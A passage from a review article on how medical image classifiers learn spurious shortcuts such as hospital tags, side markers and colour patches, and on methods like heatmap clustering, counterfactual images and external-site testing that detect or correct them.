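| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
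| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the networks did about equally well inside and outside the training hospitals. When the rates differed, their scores rose inside those hospitals and fell outside them. This is strong evidence that the networks used hospital identity, and it doesn't depend on interpreting a heatmap.

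The Mount Sinai data also contained an artifact. A network could distinguish portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The researchers understood how it did this only after looking through the films by hand. The emergency department used another manufacturer's machines, and the archive stored those films with black and white reversed.

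### COVID-19 films from separate sources

The way many developers assembled data for COVID-19 classifiers was reason enough to suspect artifacts. They took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays that others had collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. A network trained on it did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

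The researchers had expected the Valencia films to be safer training data because the positive and negative ones came from the same region. But a network trained on those films also did much worse on the other dataset. The researchers then checked some less worrying explanations, but the problem persisted with simpler models and when they counted a Valencia film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

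After these tests, the researchers made heatmaps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, or the edges of the film. The researchers also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images, to redraw negative films as positive ones and vice versa. The GAN changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also altered the borders of the film and often added or removed side markers.

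The GAN learned from the films, not from the classifier, so its changes show what a classifier could use. DeGrave and colleagues found that their classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn films to the opposite class. But the GAN could change both the lungs and the markers in the same film, so this result doesn't show which change altered the classification.

Editing the films by hand provided better evidence. When the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative film, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative film (a change in log odds of 13.85) and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive film (−5.63). At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in another negative film to its upper corners, where they tended to be in positive films, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results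 show that a marker can dominate a prediction, but they come from individual films and don't establish how often this happens.

The explanations helped in this case. The failed external test had already shown that something was wrong, but it would not have pointed to shoulder position as something to change.

DeGrave and colleagues also note that an external test can miss an artifact. Positive and negative films differed in the patient's position in both of their datasets, so a classifier that used position could keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube that a classifier may learn to detect. That could work at any hospital, but the classifier might miss untreated patients in the emergency department. In such cases, an explanation could reveal an artifact that a test at another hospital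 would not.

### Hip fractures

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,557 hip radiographs from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. Several of them had worked on the pneumonia study, so they already knew that networks could recognize which hospital a film came from. When they grouped the films by visual similarity, the groups mainly reflected which scanner had taken each film. A model could identify the scanner with an AUC of 1.00 but detected fractures with an AUC of only 0.78. The paper reports no heatmaps or feature lists.

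To find out what the fracture score depended on, the researchers built matched test sets by pairing each film that showed a fracture with the fracture-free film whose patient and circumstances were most similar. A model that detects the fracture itself should do about as well on matched films as on unmatched ones, while a model that relies on the matched variables should do worse.

| Variables matched | AUC |
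|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The model did no better than chance when everything was matched. A separate model that used only hospital variables, which included the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, had an AUC of 0.89. Adding the film didn't improve it.

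Other papers tend to simplify this result. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* says the model relied on the scanner type. But matching on patient variables had already lowered the AUC from 0.77 to 0.67, and the last step added the scanner and several other variables to the matching at once. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the scanner alone explains the result.

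The model's design probably made it more likely to rely on these variables. The researchers used a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced its output to the ten numbers that captured the most variation between films. This step may have lost much of the information about fractures, which change a small part of a film. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. By contrast, another group's network, which zoomed in on the hip joint at high resolution, had an AUC of 0.99 on both random and matched films, though there were fewer variables to match.

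Some of the information the model used was medically relevant. A recent fall is a good reason to suspect a fracture, but a doctor who already knows about the fall may count it twice if the model has also inferred it from the radiograph. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient data as if they were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but a heatmap would not help the doctor correct for it, because it highlights regions of the radiograph without showing that the model inferred a fall from them.

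### Colored patches in skin images

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes a widely used collection of skin-lesion images. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) used a version in which 46% of the 19,298 benign images contained a colored patch for calibrating the camera, and none of the 2,506 malignant images did. Researchers already knew about this imbalance, and earlier studies had found that classifiers relied on the patches. To measure how much, Nauta and colleagues added patches to some images and painted over them in others.

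Replacing the patches in benign images with artificial skin lowered the share that the classifier correctly called benign from 99.9% to 78.8%. Adding a patch to malignant images had a much larger effect, lowering the share of cancers the classifier detected from 88.6% to 19.1%. Painting artificial skin over the same spot didn't cause a comparable drop, so the drop came from the patch itself rather than from hiding the skin beneath it.

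*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) cites this study for the claim that a network misses 68% of malignant cases when the patch is absent. This reverses the experiment, because no malignant image in the collection had a patch, and the classifier detected most of these cancers until the researchers added patches to the images.

Nauta and colleagues also trained a classifier on images from which they had removed all the patches. Its detection rate still fell from 83.9% to 51.2% when they added patches to malignant images. They suggest that the unfamiliar object may have made the classifier's predictions unreliable. So part of the drop in the first classifier's detection rate may not reflect a learned link between patches and benign lesions. The two classifiers performed about equally well on ordinary test images, so held-out accuracy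 would not have shown which one relied more on patches.

In the same study, the researchers found another likely artifact by accident. To check their method, they painted artificial skin over random parts of images without patches. In a few cases, the predicted probability of cancer dropped sharply because the paint had covered a ruler's markings. An earlier paper had noted that rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions.

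More recent networks have the same weakness. Le and colleagues trained five types of network on ISIC images and added patches to malignant test images. Overall accuracy was between 83% and 86%, but accuracy on each network's worst group of images was only 12% to 42%. For one network, they used heatmaps to find the internal units that responded mainly to the patch, then switched those units off. Its accuracy on malignant images with patches rose only from 37% to 40%.

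### Odd features that people found by reading the model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program learned readable rules from the data, including one that said asthma lowered the risk. Doctors recognized that this rule was dangerous and could explain the pattern behind it. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment made them more likely to survive than other patients. The researchers decided not to use a more accurate neural network because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model that shows the effect of each feature as a graph. They found the asthma pattern again and noted that experts could correct it by editing the graph.

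The artifact is asthma's apparent protective effect, which reflects how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma. Asthma itself isn't strictly an artifact, because it is relevant to pneumonia. An external test might well not reveal the artifact, since other hospitals probably give such patients extra care too.

The other case comes from intensive care. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths from a large number of variables in patient records, without anyone selecting the variables first. A closer look at the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. Abgrall and colleagues warn that the predictions could go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed. A visit probably also reflects what staff and family already believe about the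 patient's chances, so the doctor may learn little from a prediction based on it.

Both discoveries involved named variables from health records, like the items in a short feature list. A doctor who reads that asthma lowers the risk of death sees the problem at once. This is some reason to expect lists to reveal artifacts better than heatmaps do, though it is inferred from only two cases. Caruana and colleagues' graphs are the model itself, so they can't misrepresent it the way a surrogate model can, and they show the effect of asthma across all patients rather than for a single patient.

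### How the discoveries compare

| Case | Artifact | What first raised suspicion | What an explanation added | What confirmed the reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia radiographs | Hospital identity | Tests at other hospitals and unequal pneumonia rates | Heatmaps of a second network showed how it recognized the hospital | Changing the pneumonia rates in the training data |
| COVID-19 radiographs | Side markers and patient position | Separate sources for positive and negative films, then a failed external test | Heatmaps and redrawn films suggested what to test | Swapping markers and moving shoulders |
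| Hip fractures | A mixture of patient and hospital variables | Earlier research and the grouping of films by scanner | None reported | Test sets matched on these variables |
| Skin lesions | Colored patches | A known imbalance in the images | None needed to find the patches | Adding and removing patches |
| Asthma and pneumonia | Extra care for patients with asthma | A readable rule | The rule itself raised the suspicion | Doctors' knowledge of hospital practice |
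| Deaths in intensive care | A priest's visit | Apparently, inspection of the model | It apparently raised the suspicion | No test described by Abgrall and colleagues |

In all four imaging cases, something other than a heatmap raised the suspicion of an artifact. The COVID-19 case is the only one of the four in which explanations of the suspected classifier helped identify the artifact. As far as these accounts show, none of the six discoveries began with a doctor reading a LIME or SHAP list for one patient.

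### Artifacts that nobody found

The fact that explanations came first in two of the six cases doesn't show that they reveal a third of artifacts. A detection rate is the number of artifacts found divided by the number present in the classifiers that people inspected, and published cases provide only the first number. Suppose ten papers each report an artifact that someone noticed in a feature list. The detection rate would be 50% if people had read lists for 20 faulty classifiers, but 1% if they had read lists for 1,000.

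The missing cases include explanations that looked reasonable and that people believed. The COVID-19 literature hints at how common these might be. DeGrave and colleagues cite six papers as examples of training on separately sourced films, and three of the six have "explainable" or "interpretability" in their titles. It isn't clear from the titles what those explanations showed or whether anyone questioned them, but developers who had explanations evidently still trained and published classifiers on data with this flaw. The heatmaps that DeGrave and colleagues made sometimes highlighted the lungs, so a developer who happened to look at those could easily have felt reassured.

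Most classifier failures probably never become case reports. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) reports that a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19, and that artifacts such as patient positioning and text annotations were a major reason. Few of the failed models have been investigated closely enough to show exactly what they relied on.

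Some artifacts, like the blur in the tests with planted artifacts, are also hard to show in a heatmap. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested datasets directly and found that image sharpness and contrast could be used to predict the label in COVIDx, an open collection of COVID-19 X-rays. Three collections curated by medical professionals did not have this problem.

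Selective publication may also make explanations look less useful than they are. A developer who sees a patient ID at the top of a feature list will probably delete the column without writing a paper about it. The published cases could therefore leave out many easy successes as well as many failures, and nobody knows which group is larger.

Later summaries can distort the record further. Abgrall and colleagues present the COVID-19 study as an example of what heatmaps and GANs can reveal, without mentioning that the classifiers had already failed on films from other hospitals. A reader of that summary would think the artifacts were discovered from the explanations alone.

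Still, case reports have an advantage over experiments with planted artifacts, because nobody chose these artifacts to suit a test. They were more complicated than a single tag in the corner of a film. Hospital identity was detectable in most regions of a radiograph, and the COVID-19 classifiers used several cues at once. The hip model used both useful facts about the patient and signs of hospital routine.

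## Methods that do not rely on reading single lists

In the imaging case reports, researchers mostly found artifacts by comparing many films or by changing the films and watching the classifier's output. Several groups have since turned these steps into general methods. How much each method helps with an artifact that users haven't been told about depends on what they must know or see before using the method.

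### Pooling explanations across many cases

Someone who opens heatmaps one at a time may happen to see only cases without the artifact. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts all the heatmaps from a dataset into clusters, so that a person can inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the procedure. The software makes a heatmap for every image and calculates how similar each one is to its nearest neighbours,

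$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th heatmap written as a string of numbers and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It links similar heatmaps into a network and uses the network's structure to give each one a few coordinates, so that closely linked heatmaps end up near each other. A person then looks at the clusters and works out what each represents. In one example, half of the images of the digit zero were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps formed two clusters, one for zeros that the classifier recognised by color and one for zeros that it recognised by shape.

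SpRAy doesn't require anyone to name the artifact beforehand, but someone has to recognise what the members of a cluster have in common. Delzer and Bender found this difficult even though they knew the answer. They used five image collections, each with one misleading feature that correlated with the label. When the feature was the brightness of a plain background, the clusters matched it almost perfectly. When it was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, only six of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy put in the opaque-watermark group belonged there. When it was the sex of the person photographed, they got no usable clusters. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they tried many settings and then drew the boundaries by hand on a plot. They doubt that someone without their prior knowledge could have reproduced the results.

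One of the failures is encouraging because SpRAy revealed an artifact that the researchers weren't looking for. In microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, it was supposed to separate the hospitals' characteristic colors. Instead, it grouped together some images that had a black bar across them, all of which showed healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender treat the bar as a distraction, but it is an artifact because it predicts the label. They didn't test whether the classifier relied on it.

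If people can't see the artifact, nobody will recognise its cluster. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method designed for this situation. It compares the classifier under test (T) with two other models. The baseline (B) learned the same task from data in which a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, is balanced across the labels. The attribute model (A) predicts that attribute from the same kind of image. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their importance in each heatmap, and takes each region's median rank over all test images to produce one ranking per model.

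If the classifier relies on signs of sex, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's. But the two could also agree because both respond to the middle of the chest, as any model might. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the baseline can account for. With $r$ for the ordinary correlation between two rankings, it equals

$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

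For example, suppose the classifier and the attribute model each have a correlation of 0.7 with the baseline. If their correlation with each other is 0.5, the partial correlation is only 0.02, so the baseline explains nearly all of their agreement. If their correlation with each other is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.61.

Achara and colleagues trained classifiers on chest X-rays in which nearly all the patients with fluid around the lungs were women and nearly all the others were men. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92. As they increased the share of men with fluid and women without it to 40% of the training data, the correlation fell to around zero. A similar experiment with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease gave a partial correlation of 0.89.

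So the method can work even when people can't see the sign of sex in the image, but someone must already suspect that the classifier uses sex and have labels for it. The method also needs enough balanced data to train the baseline. A team with such data can compare the two classifiers' accuracy on the rare combinations, and when Achara and colleagues did this, the problem was already apparent. OSCAR also shows where in the image the signal lies. Achara and colleagues tested whether this was useful by reducing the influence of the implicated regions. On photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 20.8% to 74.8% with one type of network and from 17.2% to 38.0% with another. On chest X-rays, where the signal was spread widely, it rose from 25.9% to 30.3% with one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% with the other.

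Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, developed a method that produces named concepts without requiring anyone to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. It cuts a sound clip into 100-millisecond pieces, silences different combinations of them, and fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the classifier's outputs. It keeps the most important tenth of the clip and mutes the rest. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. For each of the six, a language model extracts five concepts from the descriptions of 30 clips in a class, choosing ones that recur within that class and are absent from other classes. The final list includes only concepts that came from at least three of the six audio-language models.

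They trained classifiers on five sounds, each paired with another that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. Four classifiers did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was missing, which showed that they relied on it. For three of these, the final list included the accompanying sound, as "Laughter", "Male Speech" and "Speaking". For the fourth, which relied on wind to recognise birds, the closest match on the list was the vague "Continuous Sound". None of these concepts appeared on the lists for classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds.

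A person checking the lists would still have to sort through odd items. The list for an applause classifier trained without laughter included "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". The beep was probably music the software had cut off abruptly, and "Explosion" was a misinterpretation of the applause. Bolaños and colleagues scored the pipeline by whether a concept matched the sound they had chosen, which is easier than spotting an unknown artifact on such a list.

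Requiring a concept to recur filters out mistakes but also rare artifacts. If 2% of the cases in a class had an artifact, a random sample of 30 would contain at least two cases with the artifact only 12% of the time.

### Changing the input

A direct way to test a suspected artifact is to add it to an image or remove it and see whether the output changes. Researchers did this with the side markers in COVID-19 films and the colored patches in skin images. The average effect over $N$ images is

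$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x_i^{+}) - f(x_i)\big],$$

where $x_i^{+}$ is image $x_i$ with the artifact added. This measures influence on the output without any attribution method. But since an unfamiliar edit can disturb any classifier, as the skin patches did, it helps to make the same edit for a classifier that had no chance to learn the artifact. Someone also has to suspect the artifact first.

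To make a counterfactual image, software gradually alters an image until the classifier's prediction flips, and a person then compares the two versions. A faint pattern of noise can flip almost any image classifier's prediction without revealing anything useful, so the software makes its changes through a generative model, which has learned what realistic images look like. Delzer and Bender show two examples from a classifier that detects smiles. In one, the software changed the mouth into a smile. In the other, it left the mouth alone and made a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier relied on the watermark.

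Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses such images to correct the classifier. An expert, called the teacher, judges whether each altered image's true label has changed. If the classifier now predicts "smiling" but the teacher still sees an unsmiling face, the image is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". The classifier then trains on data in which the watermark predicts the label less reliably. The share of altered images whose new label the teacher accepts also measures how sound the classifier is. For example, if a radiologist accepted only 30 of 100 altered films, the classifier would be responding largely to something other than the disease.

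Unlike the reader of a feature list, who has to notice an item that shouldn't be there, the teacher only has to diagnose a film, as radiologists do every day. She can therefore expose an artifact without identifying it, but only if the altered films are clear enough to diagnose. Delzer and Bender found that some of the changes to the tissue images were almost invisible, and they could not tell whether these images were any good.

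### Correction with and without explanations

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways to correct a classifier. Two use no explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, where a group is a combination of label and misleading feature, such as cancerous tissue from one hospital. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, find a pattern in the network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) that corresponds to the misleading feature. P-ClArC removes this pattern, and RR-ClArC penalises the classifier for responding to it. All four methods need group labels, so someone must already know about the misleading feature.

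The researchers deliberately made the conditions hard. They made a symmetric and an asymmetric version of four collections. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class followed the misleading pattern. In the asymmetric version, the feature was rare in one class and present in half the images of the other. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing the best settings, so a rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth collection, 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, was naturally unbalanced because follicles at a later stage of growth tend to be larger, although size is not a valid criterion for the stage.

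Before correction, the classifier for the symmetric tissue images correctly classified 99.0% of the validation images but only 55.3% of a test set with equal groups. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the groups, with the worst group's accuracy in parentheses. The first column is a plain average over all nine versions.

| Correction | All nine versions | Tissue, symmetric | Tissue, asymmetric | Follicles |
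|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% (22.3%) | 55.3% (9.2%) | 75.4% (42.1%) | 72.5% (48.1%) |
| DFR | 68.8% (35.8%) | 63.2% (23.0%) | 81.8% (60.5%) | 82.7% (70.8%) |
| Group DRO | 71.3% (48.4%) | 72.6% (53.9%) | 81.0% (75.6%) | 79.2% (66.7%) |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% (47.9%) | 72.1% (62.6%) | 81.5% (65.3%) | 76.6% (66.7%) |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% (60.5%) | 81.3% (68.7%) | 75.1% (54.9%) | 79.8% (66.7%) |
| CFKD | 84.1% (63.4%) | 78.7% (45.9%) | 75.4% (36.2%) | 83.9% (66.7%) |

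CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine versions, and Delzer and Bender conclude that the methods based on explanations generally did better. However, most of CFKD's advantage came from the colored squares and the faces. On the three sets of biomedical images, its accuracy averaged 79.3%, compared with 77.6% for Group DRO, and its accuracy on the worst group was never higher than Group DRO's. On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD didn't improve average accuracy and lowered accuracy on the worst group.

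The comparison also gave CFKD some advantages. Its teacher was a second classifier, trained on balanced data, instead of a human expert. DFR had to reuse images the classifier was already trained on, although DFR's inventors recommend setting some aside. Delzer and Bender have both published work on CFKD before, so a replication by other researchers would be valuable.

However, the other methods also had help, because the researchers gave them the true group labels. The results were usually worse with labels from SpRAy, which the researchers could obtain for only five versions. RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected classifier's 72.5%.

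### A vision-language model as critic

Developers can use a model that processes both images and text to read heatmaps, instead of asking a doctor to read every one. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues tested this in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, using knee radiographs with hospital tags and skin images with colored patches. Their method scores every pixel with a version of SHAP and groups the pixels that supported the prediction into a few clusters. GPT-4o receives the image, the clusters, the correct label and an expert's short description of how to recognise each condition. It reasons about whether each cluster covers something relevant, and a second prompt turns its answer into yes or no.

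The classifier then trains further with an added penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(A_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_k\right)^2,$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ lies in a cluster that the critic rejected and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The penalty grows when small changes to rejected pixels alter the prediction.

The method also includes a way to choose which cases the critic sees. Artifacts are often easier to learn than diseases, so classifiers tend to be most confident about images that contain artifacts. On the knee radiographs, 56% of the images with the most confident predictions had a tag, compared with 25% of random images and 2% of those with the least confident predictions. A person reading feature lists could choose cases the same way.

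On both sets of medical images, the method raised accuracy for the worst-performing group without lowering overall accuracy. For the knee images, the quality of the verdicts depended heavily on the critic.

| Critic | Rejected clusters that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the classifier improved even though most of the rejected clusters contained no tag. An improvement in the classifier therefore does not prove that the critic's verdicts were right.

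The critic needed no prior description of the tags, so the method can in principle find artifacts that nobody has pointed out. But the critic judges plausibility, as a human reader would, by comparing the highlighted area with a description of the disease. It has no other information about how the classifier works. A hospital tag beside the knee fails this comparison, but an artifact inside the lung, such as one scanner's contrast, could easily pass. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that relevant and misleading features can't always be separated by location. On the knee images, the critic couldn't judge which part of the joint mattered. On the skin images, it tended to reject everything outside the lesion, whether or not there was a patch.

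They also asked 18 people with data science backgrounds to assess the results. The participants agreed with the critic's choice of clusters 88% of the time, and in 86% of cases they found that the classifier's explanations matched their expectations better after the correction. These figures measure plausibility too. If the critic and the participants share a mistaken idea of what a disease looks like, they will agree often and the classifier will learn to match that idea. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the heatmaps.

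### Looking inside the classifier

Heatmaps and feature lists relate a classifier's output to its input. Researchers can also examine the activations in between, for example by scoring how strongly each internal unit responds to an artifact. To compute the score, they need images with and without the artifact, so they must already know about it.

A high score can also mislead, because a network may encode information that it doesn't use. Achara and colleagues trained a simple model to predict patients' sex from the activations of their chest X-ray classifiers. For one type of network, the simple model's AUC was 0.92 on the classifier trained on skewed data and 0.91 on the balanced baseline, although the skewed classifier was much less accurate for its worst group. Being able to predict a patient's sex or hospital from the activations is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on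 it.

Better evidence comes from altering the activations and watching the output. P-ClArC does this with a direction $v$ (of length 1) that separates the activations of images with the artifact from those without it. It replaces each activation vector $a$ with

$$a' = a - v\,(v^{\top}a) + v\,(v^{\top}z),$$

where $z$ is the average for images without the artifact. All images then have the same value along that direction, so the later layers can't use it to tell them apart. After some further training, this raised average accuracy in all nine versions in Delzer and Bender's study. Switching off single units can have less effect, as Le and colleagues found with the units that responded to colored patches. Other units may have carried the same information.

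A sparse autoencoder looks for separate features in the activations without being told what they are. It is a small network that expands $a$ into a much longer list of features $h$ and then tries to rebuild $a$ from them:

$$h = \max(0,\,Wa + b), \qquad \hat{a} = Vh + c.$$

Training chooses the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j h_j.$$

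The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero for any one image. A unit that responded to both metal tokens and rib edges might then split into two features, one for each. Researchers name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, so the method could in principle expose an artifact nobody had suspected.

But the names can recreate the problem with short lists. Suppose a feature responds to the grain of one scanner, and the hospital uses that scanner mainly for its sickest patients. The images that activate the feature most would show badly diseased lungs, so a researcher could reasonably name the feature "severe opacity". A doctor would see a plausible list of internal features and have no reason to object. A model that writes the names could make similar mistakes, as the label "Continuous Sound" for wind suggests. The artifact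 could also be spread over many features, or lie in the part of $a$ that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

Internal features have an advantage over the items in a single list because researchers can examine the same feature across thousands of cases and switch it off to see what changes. If switching off "severe opacity" changed the predictions for healthy patients from the same scanner, the name would be wrong, but researchers would have to think of making that comparison.

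### Testing on data from other sites

Testing a classifier at another hospital doesn't require an explanation of the classifier, and nobody has to know about the artifact or be able to see it. The table compares this test with the other methods.

| Method | Must someone suspect the artifact? | Must people be able to see or name it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering heatmaps | No | Yes | Enough cases with the artifact to form a cluster |
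| OSCAR | Yes | No | Attribute labels and a balanced baseline |
| Recurring audio concepts | No | Yes | An artifact that is common within a class |
| Adding or removing the artifact | Yes | Usually | Realistic edits |
| Counterfactual images with a teacher | No | Not necessarily | A good image generator and an expert who can diagnose its images |
| Vision-language critic | No | Yes | An artifact located away from the signs of disease |
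| Unit scores | Yes | No | Examples with and without the artifact |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | Yes, to name the feature | A check on whether the classifier uses the feature |
| Test at another site | No | No | Labelled cases in which the artifact no longer predicts the label |

The last requirement is hard to meet. Some artifacts, such as the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, may predict the label at every hospital. To reveal whether a classifier relies on the tubes, a test set must include enough patients whose collapsed lungs have not been treated. To measure accuracy for one group to within about ten percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 100 labelled cases from that group. If the group makes up 1% of patients, the hospital must label about 10,000 patients chosen at random.

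Delzer and Bender's study shows the risk of using too few validation images. When a rare group has only two, a classifier that guesses has a 25% chance of getting both right, so a developer who tries dozens of settings will probably find some that pass by luck. Delzer and Bender repeatedly saw corrected classifiers score high on validation and then do poorly on the larger test set.

A hospital that knows which patients are at risk of being misclassified can collect more data from them. If it hasn't been told about an artifact, it may have only the classifier's overall accuracy to check. When the artifact affects 1% of patients, misclassifying all of them lowers that accuracy by at most one percentage point.
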